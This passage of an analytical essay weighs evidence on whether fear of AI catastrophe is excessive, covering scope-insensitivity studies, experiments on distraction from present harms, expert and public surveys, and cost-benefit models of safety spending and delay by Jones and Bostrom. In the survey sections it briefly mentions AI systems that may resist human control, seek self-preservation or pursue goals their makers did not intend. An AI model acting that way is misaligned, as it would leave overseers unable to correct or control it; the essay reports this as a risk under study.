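Exxon holds the copyright on the study, which came out three years after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Governments were using surveys of this kind to put a price on damage to nature, so an oil company stood to gain from evidence that the answers were meaningless. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the survey had a more specific flaw. It also told people what percentage of the bird population was at stake, and anyone who paid attention to that figure would have seen a small number, about 2% or less, in whichever of the three versions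 they read.

The economist Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that more than 30 other studies had asked separate groups about different amounts of a good. Most found that people would pay more for a larger amount, and he blamed the failures largely on poor survey design. But in *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups offered more for a larger set of species than for part of it, while people who answered both questions did not, the reverse of what one would expect. Passing these tests only means that people would pay something extra, not that they would pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, which few could afford.

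Carson's reply shows that people can respond to scale, but not that they always do. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, suggest that people who calculate a value respond to scale fairly steadily, while those who go by feeling respond to it much less. If so, officials who calculate a risk may be less likely to neglect its scale than voters who go by their feelings about the news.

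In "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI catastrophe, applied the bird study's finding to human extinction. He argued that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how that image makes them feel, ignoring the number of birds. Similarly, nobody can feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral, so people don't become ten times as determined to stop a risk when it grows from ten million deaths to a hundred million. He thought people respond even worse to extinction because they start to discuss it as if it were a story, and some who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

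The bird study is weak evidence for this, given Carson's objection. The finding that people's fear typically stops growing at about 100 deaths supports Yudkowsky better. But his chapter also describes a bias that could make elaborate stories of an AI takeover too convincing. People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although each added detail can only lower its probability. He also warns readers not to use his list of biases to dismiss ideas they dislike, since any such idea will seem to fit some bias.

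### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of Yudkowsky's worry in "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019), a set of studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The studies examined whether people see a bigger difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

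Only about a quarter of the British participants chose the second gap without further prompting. The share rose to nearly half when the victims were zebras, and also when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. It reached about three quarters when the researchers told participants that humanity would have a very long and good future if it survived.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. The first gap contains four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who counts deaths should choose it. That choice is a mistake only if it also matters that later generations never get to live, and philosophers disagree about that. Still, the large change in answers after a sentence or two suggests that many participants hadn't thought about the long-term future, rather than considered it and dismissed it. Participants also agreed that extinction should be prevented, so these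 results don't imply that people are indifferent to it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Research on AI itself has concentrated on a different harm of fear, which is distraction. In 2023 *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four AI researchers including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued that worrying about a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from surveillance, disinformation and AI's effect on workers. Governments pass only so many laws a year, they wrote, and academics can study only so many problems. Rules written for the wrong danger could also make it harder to deal with other problems. For example, restricting the open release of AI models makes sense to stop a runaway system, but it could make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. A *Nature* editorial from the same year, quoted in *Big bang,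 low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Richards and colleagues object to making extinction risk a global priority, though they don't want to end all research on it. They compare the case for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. The comparison works only if the probability of extinction is tiny, and many of their colleagues think it isn't. Their point about limited attention doesn't depend on this comparison and can be tested.

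Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 British participants in the second. Each participant read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

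The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause present harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, and rose less in the third, where the increase could have been chance. If the distraction claim were right, concern about present harms should have dropped. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms were more likely.

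One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a change of +0.11, with a margin of error small enough to make a true drop of 0.42 unlikely. So there may be a small distraction effect on some measures, but it is far smaller than the critics feared.

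A more serious limit is that the experiment tested the effect of a few headlines, not of years of news coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

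*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from AI's present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On that question, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while talk of extinction spread. This is somewhat reassuring, but attention to every aspect of AI has grown, and present harms might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

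### Which dangers move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated existential risk the least compelling of six themes in messages about AI. This suggests that the public is not swept up in a fear of AI catastrophe that campaigners could easily use. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each theme, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, repeating this fifteen times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth.

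The researchers, most of whom work for advocacy groups, want the public to demand regulation, and they take extinction seriously. They advise campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that the resulting rules, such as safety tests before release, will also guard against catastrophe. They had no obvious motive to find that the extinction message fails, which makes the result more believable. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place could still move many people. Weapons of mass destruction, a separate theme in the test, did moderately well. An attack with such weapons could easily count as an AI catastrophe, so the weak response may have been to extinction in the abstract and not to mass death.

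Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists signed a public warning in 2023. But searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025 after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Wiener's account of neglect would predict this, since the suicides gave people real cases to remember.

In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement a year later. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, though, so these results don't show how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk.

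In *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and superintelligence ranked 13th. Even so, participants were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except the suffering of AI systems themselves, and the rankings in the middle are too close to mean much. Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised worry by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which could have been chance. If vivid detail about AI easily caused panic, the longer descriptions should have raised worry more.

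All these studies record what people say shortly after reading a headline or a paragraph. They are useful for checking claims about public opinion, and they count against the idea that the American public is panicking about extinction. They can't show whether policy is too strict or too lax. A government could be right to spend heavily on the danger that ranks 13th and nothing on the one that ranks first, depending on how likely each is and what the precautions cost.

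### Experts and the public

A German study gives critics more support. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios for the next ten years, drawn from a list of 71. They converted the answers to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen). For "AI destroys humanity", the experts averaged −76 and the public −20. For AI that humans can no longer control, the averages were −24 and +18. The public also saw more risk and less benefit in AI overall than the experts did, much as lay people once did with nuclear power.

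These numbers are not probabilities, so −20 doesn't mean Germans put the chance of extinction at 40%. Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so roughly 25 experts judged each one. The risk ratings are even harder to interpret. The public rated AI that supervises private life as riskier than AI that destroys humanity (67 against 42), and so did the experts. Taken literally, this is absurd, because extinction is worse than surveillance. Presumably people factored in how likely they thought each outcome was, in which case they weren't neglecting probability.

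Experts disagree about AI risk, so the gap is weaker evidence that the public is too fearful than it would be if they were united. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people working in AI and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that may come to resist them. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, and some respondents evidently held both.

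Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% were reasonably familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew such terms worried more, but the correlation is weak, and the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants one of four passages to read, ranging from a dramatic near-future scenario to an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. The percentages are rough, because only about 10% of those he contacted replied and some of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. They also predate the advances of 2026.

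Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast instead of using questionnaires. They used language models to break down the guests' arguments and find where optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, the two groups rarely disagreed about present facts or values. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They differ on how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

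## What caution and neglect would cost

Calling a response to AI an overreaction requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is, how much of that risk the response removes, what the loss would be worth, and what the response costs. Economists have a reasonable figure for the value of a life, but they have to assume most of the rest. The calculation is still useful because it shows how large the risk must be to justify a given precaution.

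Some precautions, such as paying people to test AI systems, cost money, while others slow AI down and delay its benefits. A person could sensibly want to spend heavily on safety and still oppose any delay.

### What safety is worth in money

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The usual American value of a statistical life is $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but spread over twenty years it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people alive now, and it avoids scope insensitivity because it multiplies by the number of lives.

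Jones considers 1% a conservative figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice for a larger risk might seem reasonable. He admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Anyone who thinks the Covid response was itself an overreaction will not be persuaded by the comparison.

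The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no amount of spending can guarantee. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending removes only part of it. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of it cannot be removed, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. A third of all the runs justified no spending, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

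These figures look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model values a life in years of income but counts ten years of spending as if it were one. By the simple arithmetic Jones starts from, his baseline case wouldn't justify any spending, because the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety. If the risk were 5% and nothing else changed, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth. His conclusion that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP is therefore doubtful for risks around 1%, but much better supported at the levels many AI researchers give.

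It may be better to ask how much a given budget must reduce the risk to be worth spending. Spending one percent of GDP for a year, about $850 per person, is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of being killed by AI by about 1 in 12,000. If the risk is 1%, the spending has to remove a little under a hundredth of it. In his baseline, Jones assumes it would remove less than half that much, but he chose that figure for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

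### Which probability to use

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), seems to supply the missing probabilities. The researchers surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

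These numbers don't belong in Jones's formula, though. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses, about 0.3% of American GDP. It also counted some harms to democracy and privacy. An expert who expected a very expensive series of cyberattacks could therefore give a high number without fearing extinction.

The value of removing the risk depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Removing the risk would be worth $1,000 to $35,000 per person if such an event killed everyone, and $100 to $3,500 if it killed one person in ten. People who agree on the value of a life can therefore differ several hundredfold on what safety is worth.

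The experts may also be more worried than most of their colleagues, because some volunteered for the study and each rated only risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

The study is more helpful on whether precautions work. The experts also estimated the risks in a world where governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the chance from AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend fell by 8 points to 9%. If modest measures could halve a risk, money would buy far more safety than Jones assumes. But the researchers didn't define the measures or ask what they would cost, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

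*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if a regulator believes a risk estimate that is far too high, which it calls "hyperanxiety". It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI disasters and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

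In the model, a regulator bans or delays AI once the estimated losses pass a "red line". If the underwriters are as frightened as the storytellers, one greatly inflated estimate can push the total over the line. This is more likely early on, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. Keeping the two jobs separate makes a false alarm less likely if the underwriters are calmer than the storytellers and become more sceptical as the stories get more extreme. The model also covers the opposite mistake, in which an analyst who considers only past disasters underestimates how often new ones will occur.

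Separating the jobs seems sensible, but Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters will be sceptical of the right claims. An underwriter who discounts every prediction of catastrophe would also discount a correct one. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, so it can show how a regulator might ban AI by mistake but not how much would be lost.

### What delay would cost

An earlier model does include the benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should keep using an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Each extra year of use adds 10% to consumption but carries that 1% risk, so it is worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

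How long people should keep using AI depends on their risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a 1% annual risk of extinction and the lowest risk aversion Jones considers, they should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk is about 33%. At the next level they should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk, and at the highest they should accept only a 2% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whatever their risk aversion, so the result depends heavily on a number nobody knows. Jones says he made up the annual risks to illustrate the point.

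People may reasonably accept more risk from AI if it also helps them live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra spending does, and a person who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI instead. If AI halved death rates, even people at the highest level of risk aversion would accept a risk of about 25%.

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He therefore likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

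His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

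(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Because a launch can be delayed rather than abandoned, Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and a person has a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. When the risk is 50%, a year of research removes five percentage points, which is well worth the wait. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year removes less than two points, which no longer makes up for the people who die waiting. Starting from 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. In most of his cases it is shorter, and when the starting risk is low, it is zero.

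In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This is much less reckless than the 97% figure sounds, and it gives some support to people who want a pause late in development.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, though much of Bostrom's reputation rests on arguing that future generations matter enormously. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the calculation that includes future people for later work, but the limit determines the result. If future people count, extinction destroys far more than a few decades of delay does. Bostrom notes that a 2003 paper of his showed that,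 on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Häggström also doubts that people would accept as much risk as the model assumes. He thinks the average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom allows for some risk aversion, but too little to meet this objection. The typical value he takes from health economics would lower the 97% in his simple rule only to about 93%.

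The surgery comparison also has an obvious gap, because patients consent to their own operations. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. A majority vote would still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it. But letting a small group of developers decide for everyone is clearly worse, and a longer average life expectancy wouldn't entitle them to do so.

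Bostrom's medical assumptions are also generous. He assumes that a successful launch would soon lower everyone's death rate to nearly that of a young person, and most versions of his model assume that medicine would make no comparable progress without it. He says that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. He also cautions that a real pause could go wrong in ways his equations leave out. It might drive the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. These are guesses about politics, but they matter more to most actual proposals than the 1,400-year figure does.

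### What governments have done so far

Congress's slow progress on AI bills suggests that the United States may not be overreacting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in mid-September 2026, senators had introduced or planned three AI bills, including one to ban superintelligence, but said that none would advance. Two days later, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

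By 4 December the proposals were stronger, but none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

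But a country can restrict AI without passing a law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. So the lack of legislation doesn't show that the government is doing nothing, or that its caution has no downsides.

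Under Bostrom's assumptions, which are about as unfavourable to delay as any, waiting three months for an audit exposes the average person to about a 0.6% chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. By this rough estimate, the audit is worth waiting for if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. An ordinary new model won't end ageing, so delaying it does much less harm, though the model may also be less dangerous. Limits on the growth of capabilities could delay superintelligence by years instead of months, so they would have to reduce risk far more to be justified.

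Safety groups think the government is still doing too little. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. That is a good reason to doubt the commitments, but showing that the government is doing too little also requires an estimate of how much danger binding rules would remove.

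Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe the opposite problem. In a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk, published in *AI and Ethics*, they argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions" and drawing attention away from present harms. In 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The review's main American example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made companies liable for some harms.

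These examples show that the fear has influence, but not that it has been expensive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so companies never had to comply with it. Bareis and colleagues say Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, even though Andreessen calls the fear a moral panic.

Current spending points more towards underreaction than overreaction. One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, about six times the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research. AI safety almost certainly gets far less than that, though the exact amount depends on what one counts. For example, a test that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas is partly a safety measure and partly ordinary quality control. A low budget is a mistake only if more money would buy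 enough safety, and Jones had to assume how much it would buy.

The rules already in force could provide better evidence. California passed a narrower law in 2025, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Economists could add up what companies spend to comply and check whether new models reach Europeans later than Americans. They would also need to estimate the harm prevented, which is harder than it was for Germany's nuclear phase-out.
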